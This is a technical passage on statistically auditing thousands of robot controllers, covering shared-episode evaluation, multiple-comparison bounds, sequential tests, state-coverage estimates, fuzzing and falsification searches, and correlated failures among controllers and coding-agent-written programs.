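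For deterministic controllers in a simulator, the procedure for collecting disagreements applies this idea more directly. One controller leads for 1,000 episodes while the auditor queries the other 1,999 controllers. If another controller agrees with the leader throughout an episode, it would have produced the same episode, so the result counts for both. If it disagrees, it takes over from the first state where they differ and finishes the episode.

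Suppose each of the other controllers disagrees at some point in 40 of the 1,000 episodes. The auditor then needs about 81,000 runs, many of them partial, to get 1,000 results for every controller. Running every controller separately would take two million runs. Skipping the 40 reruns and relying on the 960 matching episodes would miss any difference in safety between the two controllers being compared, because it shows up only in the other 40.

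### One sampling plan for all the controllers

CAESAR, a two-phase method from Chen and colleagues, designs a single mixture of policies to run and uses the resulting data to evaluate every controller.

In the first phase, it roughly estimates how often each controller visits each state and chooses each action there. It then looks for the mixture that works best for the controller it serves worst. In the second phase, it collects episodes from that mixture and weights the rewards at each step by

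d(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where d(s, a) is how often the controller under evaluation takes action a in state s at that step, and μ(s, a) is how often the mixture does. These weights depend on where the robot is at each step and what it does there, regardless of how it got there. This avoids the long products of action probabilities. The overlap condition now applies to states and actions, so the mixture has to include every state-action pair that affects a controller's result.

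Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed is

n ≈ (H⁴/ε²) × Σ_h max_k Σ_(s,a) d_k,h(s, a)² / μ_h(s, a).

For each step h, the inner sum measures how poorly the mixture matches controller k. The formula takes the largest inner sum across controllers at each step and adds these values over all steps. If the mixture matches a controller exactly, the inner sum is 1. If the mixture is half one controller and half another, and the two never share a state-action pair, the sum is 2 for either controller.

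Controllers E and F make the same move from the same cell at five steps and differ at the other two, so the total is 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9, compared with 14 if they were evaluated separately. With the best mixture, the inner sum never exceeds the number of state-action pairs, however many controllers there are. The empty floor has 20 × 4 = 80 pairs, so evaluating 2,000 controllers together needs at most 80 times as many trials as evaluating one. If the state also includes one person's position, the limit rises to 1,600, which guarantees little saving over evaluating the controllers separately.

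The formula gives a much larger number of episodes when failures are rare. To tell a collision rate of 0.1% from zero, the auditor might want an error of at most 0.05%, so 1/ε² is four million. With seven steps, H⁴ is 2,401, and the sum is at least 7 even if all the controllers are identical. The product is about 67 billion episodes, before constants and logarithms. Testing the 2,000 controllers separately takes about six million episodes to bound each one's collision rate at 0.1%, if none of them fails.

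This is a worst-case guarantee, so in practice the method may need far fewer episodes. Chen and colleagues suspect that H⁴ could be reduced to H². They attribute the H⁴ to CAESAR estimating the weights one step at a time, so that errors at early steps carry over to later ones. They also believe it is possible to derive a bound that accounts for how much the results vary. Such a bound would matter a great deal for collisions, because the results of a controller that almost never collides hardly vary.

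CAESAR also ignores state-action pairs that it estimates to be very rare, which can change a controller's result by up to ε/2. It could therefore estimate a collision rate below ε/2 as zero. This makes CAESAR more useful in a safety audit for choosing which policies to run than for estimating failure rates.

### Rough estimates for a trillion policies

CAESAR can build its mixture from any deterministic policies, including ones outside the audit, so it needs rough visit frequencies for all of them. The empty floor has about 1.1 trillion such policies, too many to run individually. A part of the method called MARCH instead estimates the frequencies from a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the numbers of steps, states and actions.

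This is possible because the environment responds to an action in the same way no matter which policy chose it. Once the auditor knows what tends to happen when a robot drives east from a certain cell, they can use that information for every policy that drives east there. The empty floor has only 80 state-action pairs at each of seven steps, or 560 combinations.

MARCH first collects episodes that explore the floor, so that the data include every state that some policy could reach reasonably often. It then works forward one step at a time, using the recorded transitions and a policy's visit frequencies at one step to calculate that policy's frequencies at the next. All the policies are evaluated with the same transitions, so adding another requires more computing but no more episodes.

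The estimates can be rough because they only determine which policies to run. A poor plan means the second phase needs more episodes, but the final weights come from a separate, more accurate calculation. Chen and colleagues require frequencies within a quarter of the true value, with a small fixed error allowed for very rare pairs. If a controller enters a cell in 1% of episodes, about 6,000 episodes are enough to estimate that frequency to within 0.25 percentage points with 95% confidence. Getting within 0.01 points would take about 3.8 million. In general, halving ε doubles the number of episodes needed for the rough estimates and quadruples the number needed for the second phase.

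The approach works only if there are few enough states for the data to cover. Even the small wheeled robot with nine inputs has too many states, and a robot with a camera has far more.

### One decision per trial

*Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (Dragazis, Chen and Pacchiano, 2026) avoids listing the states, but only for tasks with one decision per trial, called contextual bandits. In each trial, a situation occurs, the policy chooses an action, and a reward follows.

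PRISMA, a method published in October 2026, describes each combination of situation and action by d numbers, called features. It assumes that the average reward is a weighted sum of these features, with the same unknown weights for every policy. Estimating the weights once is then enough to evaluate all the policies.

In a warehouse version, the auditor could save many moments when a person appears ahead of the robot. A controller chooses one of four manoeuvres (brake, continue, steer left or steer right), and then a fixed program takes over. In the simplest model, each manoeuvre has its own collision rate, so the auditor estimates four rates instead of 2,000. If braking never leads to a collision and continuing does 45% of the time, a controller that brakes 97% of the time and continues 3% of the time has a collision rate of 1.35%.

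PRISMA first queries every policy in the same sample of situations, without carrying out any of the actions. It uses the answers to calculate which mixture of policies would make the largest uncertainty in any policy's estimate as small as possible. It then runs that mixture, observes the rewards and fits the coefficients. To get each policy's estimate, it multiplies the coefficients by that policy's average features, which come from another round of queries.

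The number of rewards needed grows roughly as

c × max(1, ρ*) × log(K) / ε²,

where c depends on known limits on the size of the features, coefficients and noise. The quantity ρ* measures how hard it is to serve all the policies with one mixture, and it is never larger than d. With ten features and 95% confidence, going from 20 policies to 2,000 raises the guaranteed number of trials by only about half if everything else stays the same. The number of queries still grows in proportion to K, since every situation requires one per policy, but network evaluations are cheap compared with trials.

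The assumption about rewards is strong. In the four-manoeuvre model, a controller that continues only when the person is far away gets the same collision rate for continuing as one that continues at close range. To distinguish them, the features would have to include distance and probably speed. Dragazis and colleagues also require each policy's behaviour to vary across all the features, so a controller that never steers left would break this condition in the four-manoeuvre model.

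They name tasks with several decisions as a natural next step. In these tasks, a robot's earlier actions affect which situations it meets later, so the auditor can no longer query every policy on one common sample of situations.

### Bounds that hold for all controllers at once

Suppose the auditor now has a clean record for each of the 2,000 controllers. If the company wants to rely on all 2,000 bounds together, the auditor needs simultaneous bounds, because on average up to 100 of the individual 95% bounds may be wrong.

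The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of controllers. Each bound may then be wrong with probability at most 0.0025%, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. For clean records, the number of episodes needed for a given bound is proportional to the logarithm of 1 divided by the permitted error. That logarithm rises from 3.0 to 10.6, so the auditor needs about 3.5 times as many clean episodes, or about 10,600 per controller instead of 3,000 for a bound of 0.1%.

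The correction grows slowly with the number of controllers. For 20,000 controllers instead of 2,000, each would need only 22% more episodes. The correction also doesn't require the controllers' results to be independent, which matters when they share trials.

If the 1,000 shared results per controller from the stitched simulator test show no failures, the auditor can bound every controller's failure rate at about 1.05% simultaneously. The 50 separate episodes per controller take more runs and give a looser bound of 19%. With 33 controllers and 3,030 episodes each, correcting for bounding all the controllers at once raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.21%.

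### The best scorer looks better than it is

A company that tests many controllers will often install the one with the best score. That score is usually too optimistic, because it tends to be partly due to luck.

In an extreme case, all 2,000 controllers have the same failure rate of 10%, and the auditor runs each for 50 episodes. About ten of them will have no failures. If the company picks one of these, the 95% upper bound for a single controller is 5.8%, well below the true 10%. A controller chosen before the test would have no failures only 0.5% of the time, but the best of 2,000 is almost certain to have none. The simultaneous bound of 19% remains valid because it covers every controller, including the one the company picks.

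Testing the winner again with new episodes requires less testing overall. The ordinary bound applies if the company chooses the controller before this second test and the auditor ignores the earlier results. After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the auditor can bound the failure rate at 0.1%. If the winner fails the second test and the company moves on to the runner-up, the auditor has to correct for two attempts.

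The bias also affects comparisons between training recipes. If an engineer reports the best of 200 seeds for a new recipe and the best of five for an old one, the new recipe can look better even if the two are equally good.

### Stopping a comparison early

With only a few candidates left, an auditor may want to know whether one is really better than another. Deciding whether to add trials after looking at the results invalidates most standard tests, just as it does the zero-failure bound. Auditors may be tempted to do this because trials on physical robots are slow, for example by running 20 and adding more if the results are unclear. With five evenly spaced looks, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 14%.

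Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester sets a maximum number of trials per policy and an acceptable false-positive rate. Before testing begins, a program works out which combinations of success counts would be clear enough to stop testing after each possible number of trials.

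In the experiments, the program spread the permitted error evenly over the trials. With a 5% limit and at most 500 trials, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points to the error allowed so far. At each trial, the program makes the set of results that would stop the test as large as it can without exceeding that total. If neither policy is clearly better by the last trial, the test ends undecided.

The table shows some of the results. The limit on false positives was 5% for the physical robots and 1% for the simulated ones. The spill task compares one policy's performance on unfamiliar and familiar objects, and the other tasks compare two policies.

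| Task | Success rates | Trials available per side | Trials STEP needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, physical robot | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, physical robot | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, physical robot | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |
| Putting a spoon on a towel, simulated | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket, simulated | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
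| Stacking cubes, simulated | 0% and 3.0% | 500 | 225 |

On the three simulated tasks together, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than two existing sequential tests, which needed 554 and 578. One of the older tests was faster on the eggplant comparison, which it settled in 125 trials. Setting a generous maximum number of trials adds few trials in practice. For the towel, raising the maximum from 50 to 500 increased the number needed from 19 to 23.

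An undecided result doesn't mean two policies are equally good. For the carrot task, Snyder and colleagues calculate that the tester would have to allow up to 500 trials per policy to confirm a difference of that size reliably.

Comparing several controllers requires another correction. Ten finalists make 45 pairs, so keeping the overall chance of a false positive to at most 5% requires testing each pair at about the 0.11% level. Comparing each finalist only with the controller already in use takes ten tests, each at the 0.5% level.

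Comparing controllers on rare collisions still takes many episodes. To distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, a fixed-size test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 18,500 episodes per controller. Stopping early can reduce the average number of episodes, but a test based on ordinary episodes will still need thousands.

One way to get more information from each trial is to use a graded score instead of success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, do this with a test called N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1. The test starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

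1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score).

The tester chooses ξ, which lies between 0 and 1, using only earlier results. If the new policy is no better on average, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop and declare the new policy better once it does. If ξ is fixed at 0.5 and the new policy always scores 0.8 while the old one always scores 0.4, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.2, and the evidence passes 20 after 17 pairs.

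The researchers used data from more than 4,500 trials on physical robots and 2,000 in simulation. They report needing up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests based on success or failure.

A warehouse auditor could score each episode by the robot's shortest distance to a person, but averaging these scores can hide rare collisions, just as average reward can. A controller that stays two metres away in 99% of episodes and hits someone in the rest averages 1.98 metres, so N-SCORE would favour it over one that always stays one metre away.

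## Measuring and widening the range of states tried

A failure rate holds only for the conditions tested, so an auditor who reports one should also report which states the population entered, estimate how often further episodes would enter new states, and search for dangerous states that ordinary episodes rarely reach.

### Dividing the states into cells

Real robots almost never enter exactly the same state twice, so the auditor groups similar states into state cells. One state cell might contain every state in which the loaded robot is moving at top speed in the south-west corner of the floor and a person two floor cells east of it is walking north. State coverage is the share of state cells that at least one episode has entered.

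The number of state cells grows very quickly with the number of variables. In the warehouse, the robot and one person can each be in 20 places, which gives 400 state cells. Recording whether the person is standing still or walking in one of four directions, which of three speeds the robot has, and whether it is loaded multiplies the number by 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. Each further person multiplies it by 20 × 5 = 100.

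| Variables recorded | State cells | Pairs of values |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the robot and one person | 400 | 400 |
| Also the person's direction, the robot's speed and its load | 12,000 | 831 |
| Also a second person's position and direction | 1.2 million | 2,181 |
| Also a third person's position and direction | 120 million | 4,156 |

If episodes average ten states each, 100,000 episodes contain a million states, so they can reach less than 1% of the 120 million cells.

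The last column shows an easier target, borrowed from combinatorial software testing. The trials only have to include every pair of values from two different variables, and a single state with five variables covers ten pairs. But suppose the robot collides only when it is loaded, moving at top speed and approaching a person who is walking across its path. The trials could include every pair of these conditions without including all three together.

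For robots with many continuous readings, *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) uses t-SNE to place similar states close together on a flat map, then counts the occupied squares of a grid on that map. This count is only a rough guide because t-SNE draws a new map for each batch of episodes, so the same state can land in a different square each time and be counted again.

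State coverage also gives every cell equal importance, whereas boundary coverage counts only cells that contain boundary states. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) defines a boundary state as one from which an accident is still avoidable, but where at least one action can make it certain. For example, a robot driving towards a person may have just enough room to stop if it brakes now. Suppose the trials have entered 9,000 of the 12,000 state cells, but only 120 of 300 known boundary cells. State coverage is then 75%, but boundary coverage, which is more relevant to safety, is 40%.

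For each cell, the auditor should record how many episodes, controllers and recipes have entered it. If only one controller has entered a cell, the other 1,999 are untested there, and the trials may not overlap enough to estimate those controllers' failure rates.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Many testing methods assume that trying a wider range of behaviour exposes more errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on testing neural networks in this way, and still lists the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites several studies of ordinary software in which the share of a program's code run by automatically generated tests was a poor indicator of how well those tests found faults.

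*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compared random testing of trained controllers with three search programs on simulated tasks. The researchers ran each method ten times per task, with 5,000 tests in each run. They measured coverage on a grid of 2,500 cells that described the controller's behaviour instead of single states. For the spacecraft task, the grid recorded where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. The table shows approximate differences from random testing.

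| Task | Search program | Behaviour cells covered | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | MAP-Elites | 14% more | Up to 206% more |
| Landing a spacecraft | Novelty search | Up to 20% more | Up to 152% more |
| Landing a spacecraft | MDPFuzz | No difference | No difference |
| Walking on two legs | MAP-Elites | 8% more | 30% more |
| Walking on two legs | Novelty search | No difference | 56% more |
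| Walking on two legs | MDPFuzz | No difference | 17% more |
| Driving a taxi | MAP-Elites | 7% more | Up to 12% more |
| Driving a taxi | Novelty search | No difference | 23% fewer |
| Driving a taxi | MDPFuzz | No difference | 27% fewer |

Every program that covered more cells than random testing also found more faults, but the size of the gain in coverage was a poor predictor of the number of faults. With the spacecraft, novelty search covered more cells than MAP-Elites but found fewer faults. In the other two tasks, novelty search covered about as many cells as random testing, yet it found many more faults in one and fewer in the other.

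Coverage can show where testing is missing, but a high value is not evidence that a controller is safe. If a controller collides in one out of 100 visits to a cell, a single visit has a 99% chance of missing the fault. A cell can also combine states that require different responses, such as a person looking at the robot and a person walking backwards.

### Estimating how often new cells will turn up

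State coverage is also weak because some of the 3,000 cells not yet entered may be physically impossible. The auditor can instead estimate how often further episodes would enter new cells, which doesn't require listing the possible ones.

Ecologists face the same problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme applies their methods to software testing, where each test is a catch and each kind of program behaviour is a species. The central tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. For cells and episodes, it works as follows:

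1. Suppose each episode enters a particular cell with probability p. The probability that n episodes all miss the cell and the next one enters it is p(1 − p)^n.
2. The probability that exactly one of the n episodes enters the cell is np(1 − p)^(n − 1), because the one entry could happen in any of the n episodes.
3. Dividing the second probability by n gives p(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is almost the same as the first when p is small. When p is large and there are many episodes, both are practically zero.
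4. Adding up the first probability over all cells gives the expected number of new cells in the next episode. Adding up the second gives the expected number of cells that exactly one episode enters.

If Q₁ is the number of cells that exactly one episode has entered, then

new cells per further episode ≈ Q₁/n.

The auditor doesn't need to know p for any cell, or how many cells exist. Treating each recorded episode in turn as the last one also shows why the formula works. A cell would have been new in that episode only if no other episode had entered it. Q₁ is the total number of such cells, so Q₁/n is the average number of new cells per episode.

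Suppose the warehouse auditor has run all 100,000 episodes, 50 for each controller, and finds 400 cells that exactly one episode entered. The estimate is 400/100,000, or 0.004 new cells per further episode. One episode can enter several new cells, so at most about 0.4% of further episodes will enter any.

The true share may be lower because an episode that enters one new cell often enters several. A robot that takes an unusual turn, for example, may enter five new cells in a row. To estimate the share directly, the auditor can count the episodes that contain at least one of the 400 cells. If 80 episodes do, about 0.08% of further episodes will enter a new cell.

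The counts also give a rough idea of how many cells are still to be found. If Q₂ is the number of cells that exactly two episodes have entered, an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao puts the number of undiscovered cells at

Q₁² / (2Q₂)

or more. With 400 cells entered once and 200 entered twice, that is at least 400. Using this figure in Böhme's extrapolation formula, another 100,000 episodes would enter about 253 new cells. So doubling the testing would raise state coverage from 75% to only about 77%. The remaining cells may be impossible, or these controllers may enter them extremely rarely.

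Böhme tested the Good–Turing estimator with a fuzzer, a program that feeds randomly altered inputs to other software. After 12 hours on an image library, 447 paths through the code had each occurred in only one of 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was less than one in a million. A simpler method, based on the time since the last new path, gave estimates that could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within a minute. In ten runs on each of six programs, the Good–Turing estimates for any one program stayed within the same order of magnitude.

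The estimate of undiscovered paths was less reliable. One run on the image library stayed at around 2,000 paths for about 65 hours, then rose suddenly to 2,500. Such jumps can happen when a program runs a section of code only for files that begin with a particular identifier. Similarly, a warehouse robot might almost never go through a certain door, but enter hundreds of new cells once it does.

The discovery estimate doesn't show whether the new cells are safe. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) discusses an objection John Rushby raised in 1992. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical behaviour changes smoothly, but software can behave completely differently after a tiny change in its input. The Good–Turing estimator avoids this problem because it predicts only how often something new will occur and doesn't assume that similar states lead to similar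 behaviour.

### Where the estimate can mislead

The estimate depends on the size of the cells. If the auditor records only the positions of the robot and one person, each of the 400 cells may have been entered by many episodes. Q₁ is then zero, and the auditor would expect no new cells. If the auditor adds a second person, 150,000 cells might each have been entered by exactly one episode, and the same trials would give an estimate of 1.5 new cells per further episode. Both estimates are correct for their definition of a cell. The auditor should choose cells so that all the states in one cell call for roughly the same response, fix them before testing, and also report the estimate for at least one finer division.

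Counting time steps instead of episodes can also make the estimate too low, because the states within an episode are closely related. Suppose the robot waited for two or more steps in 300 of the 400 cells. A count of time steps would then show only 100 cells with a single visit. Dividing 100 by a million steps and multiplying by ten steps per episode gives 0.001 new cells per episode, a quarter of the correct figure.

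The episodes must also be independent. Böhme recommends restoring the program and its surroundings to the same state before each test, because software can carry information over from one test to the next. An auditor should likewise clear a controller's memory between episodes.

Finally, the estimate holds only for more episodes from the same mix of controllers, in the same simulator, with the same distribution of starts. Böhme compares this limit to a net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. If the simulator never puts two people in the same aisle, no number of episodes will show how the controllers handle that situation.

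### Leaving out one recipe

The auditor can check how much the source matters by leaving out one training recipe at a time. Each of the ten recipes ran 10,000 episodes, so 90,000 remain each time. Suppose that, whichever recipe is left out, about 400 cells were each entered by exactly one of the remaining episodes. By the Good–Turing estimate, another 10,000 episodes from the other nine recipes would then enter about 10,000 × 400/90,000, or 44, new cells.

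The auditor compares this prediction with the number of cells that only the omitted recipe entered. For nine of the recipes, that number is between 35 and 50, so each adds about as many new cells as more episodes from the others would. The tenth recipe gives a large reward for speed, and its controllers entered 700 cells that no others did. If the company had never used that recipe, the auditor would have predicted very few new cells based on the other nine and missed almost all of those 700.

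The check therefore shows how wrong the estimate can be for a new recipe, but it can't bound the error, because an eleventh recipe could enter many more new cells than the tenth did. The comparison is also fair only if every recipe runs the same number of episodes, since a recipe with more episodes will usually reach more cells that no other recipe reaches.

A similar calculation shows why training more controllers in the same way adds little. Suppose 600 cells have each been entered by only one of the 2,000 controllers, whether in one or several of its 50 episodes. Treating each controller as one trial, the auditor can expect 600/2,000, or 0.3, new cells from each further controller trained with the same mix of recipes. A hundred new controllers would therefore add about 30 cells to the 9,000 already entered. Running the existing controllers for the same number of extra episodes, 5,000,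 would add about 20.

Networks trained with the same reward, algorithm and simulator tend to follow the same routes, even when their random seeds differ. To reach different states, the auditor needs networks trained with a different recipe, or a search designed to find those states.

Such a search changes the source of the episodes, so the auditor shouldn't mix its results with those from the ordinary trials when calculating Q₁/n. A simpler method can also widen the range of start states. Kusari used one while training a controller for CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The program repeatedly picked a random point among the possible starts, found the nearest start it had already used, and took a step from there towards the new point. Averaged over 50 runs, measured coverage after 1,000 episodes was 19.5% higher than with ordinary starts.

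### Searching from boundary states

Tappler and colleagues find boundary states by searching for any sequence of actions that completes the task. The search program tries an action, continues from the resulting state, and goes back to try another action whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The boundary states are the states on the successful route where the program had to turn back. If outcomes are random, the program repeats each action. 22 repetitions give a 90% chance of observing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time.

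A test replays the successful route up to a boundary state and then hands control to the trained controller for a fixed number of steps. Additional tests hand over slightly earlier or later. Others run every possible sequence of k actions just before the boundary state, so the number of tests grows quickly with k. With four actions and k = 3, there are 64 sequences per boundary state, or 19,200 tests for 300 boundary states. With k = 5, there are 307,200 tests.

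The researchers tried this on controllers trained to play Super Mario Bros. They ran each test ten times and let the controller play for 40 steps. The controller with the largest set of moves failed about 38% of the basic boundary tests, and the one with two moves failed about 10%. The tests that began slightly earlier or later found failures at two boundary states where the basic tests had found none. The controller with the most moves had the fewest problems at the early boundary states, which it had explored most in training.

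Every test begins in a dangerous situation, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary play. The method also covers only the boundary states along one route. Mazouni and colleagues point out that the first search can take a lot of computation if the task is difficult, and that it may find no boundary states.

### Fuzzing towards unfamiliar states

Curiosity-guided fuzzing makes small random changes to a working test, keeps the changed tests that lead to unfamiliar states, and changes those further. For example, a fuzzer testing a warehouse robot might move a person one floor cell to the left. If the robot then takes an unusual route, the fuzzer saves this starting state and next changes the person's speed.

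MDPFuzz measures how familiar a test is with Gaussian mixture models, which policy supervectors also use. It fits them to the sequences of states from earlier tests, calculates how likely a new sequence would be, and keeps the test if that likelihood is below a threshold. In the taxi task, the final states of its tests were about 40% further apart than those from random testing, and the states in which the taxi failed were up to 50% further apart. However, it found 27% fewer faults. The number of Gaussians and the threshold can also affect the results, and Mazouni and colleagues suspect that poor settings explain why MDPFuzz did no better than random testing on the spacecraft.

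Tappler and colleagues instead change the sequence of actions. Their fuzzer begins with the successful route, then inserts, removes or replaces actions, and sometimes joins parts of two sequences. It favours sequences that enter new states, earn high rewards and finish quickly, with the greatest weight on new states. The auditor can stop a sequence partway and let a trained controller take over. This puts the controller in states that its own actions might never have led to, and the recorded actions prove that those states are reachable.

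### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for the worst result within each of many kinds of behaviour, to avoid collecting near copies of one crash. Mazouni and colleagues adapted it to test controllers, using MAP-Elites.

In a warehouse version, the auditor could divide episodes into a grid by the robot's highest speed and its shortest distance to a wall. MAP-Elites starts with random tests and puts each one in the grid cell that matches what the robot did. If two tests land in the same cell, it keeps the one where the controller earned less reward. It then makes small changes to the saved tests, runs the new versions and updates the grid. By the end, the grid contains the lowest-reward test found for each combination of speed and distance.

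Novelty search favours tests whose behaviour differs most from that of the three most similar tests so far, regardless of reward. With the spacecraft, MAP-Elites found failures in up to 189% more behaviour cells than random testing, and novelty search in up to 138% more. But the final states of the failures were up to 30% closer together. The researchers think the spacecraft first touched down in many different ways, but then often crashed into the same edge of the landscape.

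The results depend on which features define the grid. For the walking robot, the researchers tried four pairs of features, including the angle of the body and the force at the joints. Depending on the pair, novelty search found from 90% more faults than random testing to about 20% fewer. MAP-Elites was more consistent and found at least 11.5% more faults than random testing with every pair. It is therefore the safer choice for an auditor who doesn't know which features matter.

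Low reward doesn't always mean danger, so a safety auditor should rank the tests in each cell by the shortest distance to a person, not by reward.

### Risk-guided falsification

Falsification is the search for a case that disproves a safety claim. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) first builds a simplified model from recorded episodes. The model groups similar states and records how often the controller moves from one group to another. A model checker, which calculates probabilities in such models, then searches for routes to unsafe groups. In one navigation task, it found a two-step route on which the estimated risk rose from −0.5 at the start to 0.99 and then to 1.0 in the danger area.

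If the model checker finds no violation, the records may simply be missing the dangerous states. A second search therefore begins with the recorded states that have the highest estimated risk:

1. Five neural networks each turn the current state and the controller's action into a vector. The networks tend to agree on familiar states, so the largest distance between any two vectors measures how unfamiliar the state is.
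2. If the state is too familiar, the program alters it in the direction that most increases the error in the controller's own reward predictions. Suppose the controller predicts a total reward of 10, then receives 1 and predicts 5 for the rest. With later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9, the second estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the error is 4.5.
3. The program estimates the risk of the controller's action in the altered state. If it exceeds a threshold, the program records a violation. Otherwise, the controller takes the action and the search continues from the next state.

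Le and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks and an insulin-dosing task. They report that it found significantly more violations, and more varied ones, than searches based on uncertainty alone or on fuzzing.

An auditor should treat these violations as leads to check. The program records a violation when the predicted risk is high, even if no accident has happened, so the oracle still has to judge what happens next. The altered states may also be impossible to reach, so the auditor should look for a sequence of actions that reaches each state, and discard the state if they can't find one.

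### Using the new states on the whole population

These searches usually test one controller at a time, but a dangerous state found with one is worth trying on all the others. The warehouse auditor can add the 300 boundary states to the reference set and query all 2,000 controllers in each of them, which takes 600,000 network evaluations without running any episodes.

Where the controllers disagree, the auditor can replay both choices and judge the outcomes as before. The auditor should still run the shared choice where they all agree, because they could all be making the same mistake. With 20 sets of random numbers per state, this takes at most 6,000 short runs.

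## Faults that every controller shares

Comparing the warehouse controllers exposed the fault at the side aisle only because most of them didn't have it. Agreement among controllers is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, especially when they share much of their training.

### What two controllers can reveal

Let θ(x) be the share of controllers that fail in state x. If the auditor draws two controllers at random and runs both from that state, the chance that one fails and the other doesn't is

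2θ(1 − θ).

| Share of controllers that fail (θ) | Neither fails | Only one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 94.1% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 97% | 0.1% | 5.8% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Comparing controllers is most likely to reveal a difference when half of them fail. When all of them fail, their results match, just as they do when all are safe.

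Testing more controllers helps if at least a few are safe, but makes no difference if every controller fails. For example, if 99% fail in a state, two controllers chosen at random differ only 2% of the time, but a random sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one that passes.

Comparing actions instead of outcomes can catch some shared faults. In the narrow aisle where people approach from both ends, some controllers reversed and others stopped, so the auditor found the situation even though both choices often led to a collision. But if all the controllers choose the same dangerous action, the auditor needs a check that doesn't depend on comparing them with each other.

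### Why failures coincide

Suppose controllers fail in 0.5% of states on average. If their failures were independent, two controllers would both fail in 0.5% × 0.5% of states, or 25 in a million. The true figure is usually higher because some states are hard for many controllers. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee modelled this effect for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Applied to controllers, the argument has three steps:

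1. In state x, two randomly drawn controllers both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Over all states, weighted by how often they occur, the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ².
3. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Two controllers from the same population fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The difference is the variance in the probability of failure across states, which can't be negative and is zero only if every state is equally hard.

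For example, let θ be 0.5 in 1% of states and zero everywhere else. Its mean is 0.005, and the mean squared is 0.000025. The mean of θ² is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so the variance is 0.002475. Two controllers fail together in 2,500 states out of a million, 100 times as many as independence predicts. Once one controller has failed, the other has a 50% chance of failing in the same state, compared with 0.5% if failures were independent.

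Taking a majority vote of three controllers doesn't help in this example. In a hard state, at least two of the three fail with probability 50%, so the vote fails in 0.5% of all states, as often as a single controller. If the controllers failed independently, the vote would fail in about 0.0075% of states.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a more general formula for two systems that may find different situations difficult. If recipes A and B have failure shares θ_A and θ_B in each state, then

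P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the two recipes tend to fail in the same states, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. If A's failures all occur in 1% of states and B's in a different 1%, their controllers never fail together. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller used this possibility to argue that deliberately different development methods can make joint failures rarer than they would be if failures were independent.

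### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each output. The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write the same Pascal program without communicating. The program had to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, based on 15 geometric conditions for points on a radar screen.

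Every version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which use language models to write and test software. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and asked each for one program. Of the 57 programs produced, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

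If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Using different languages often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the languages differed and both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faults concerned two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the circle through all three has a radius of about 5, but a circle of radius 1 can contain them.

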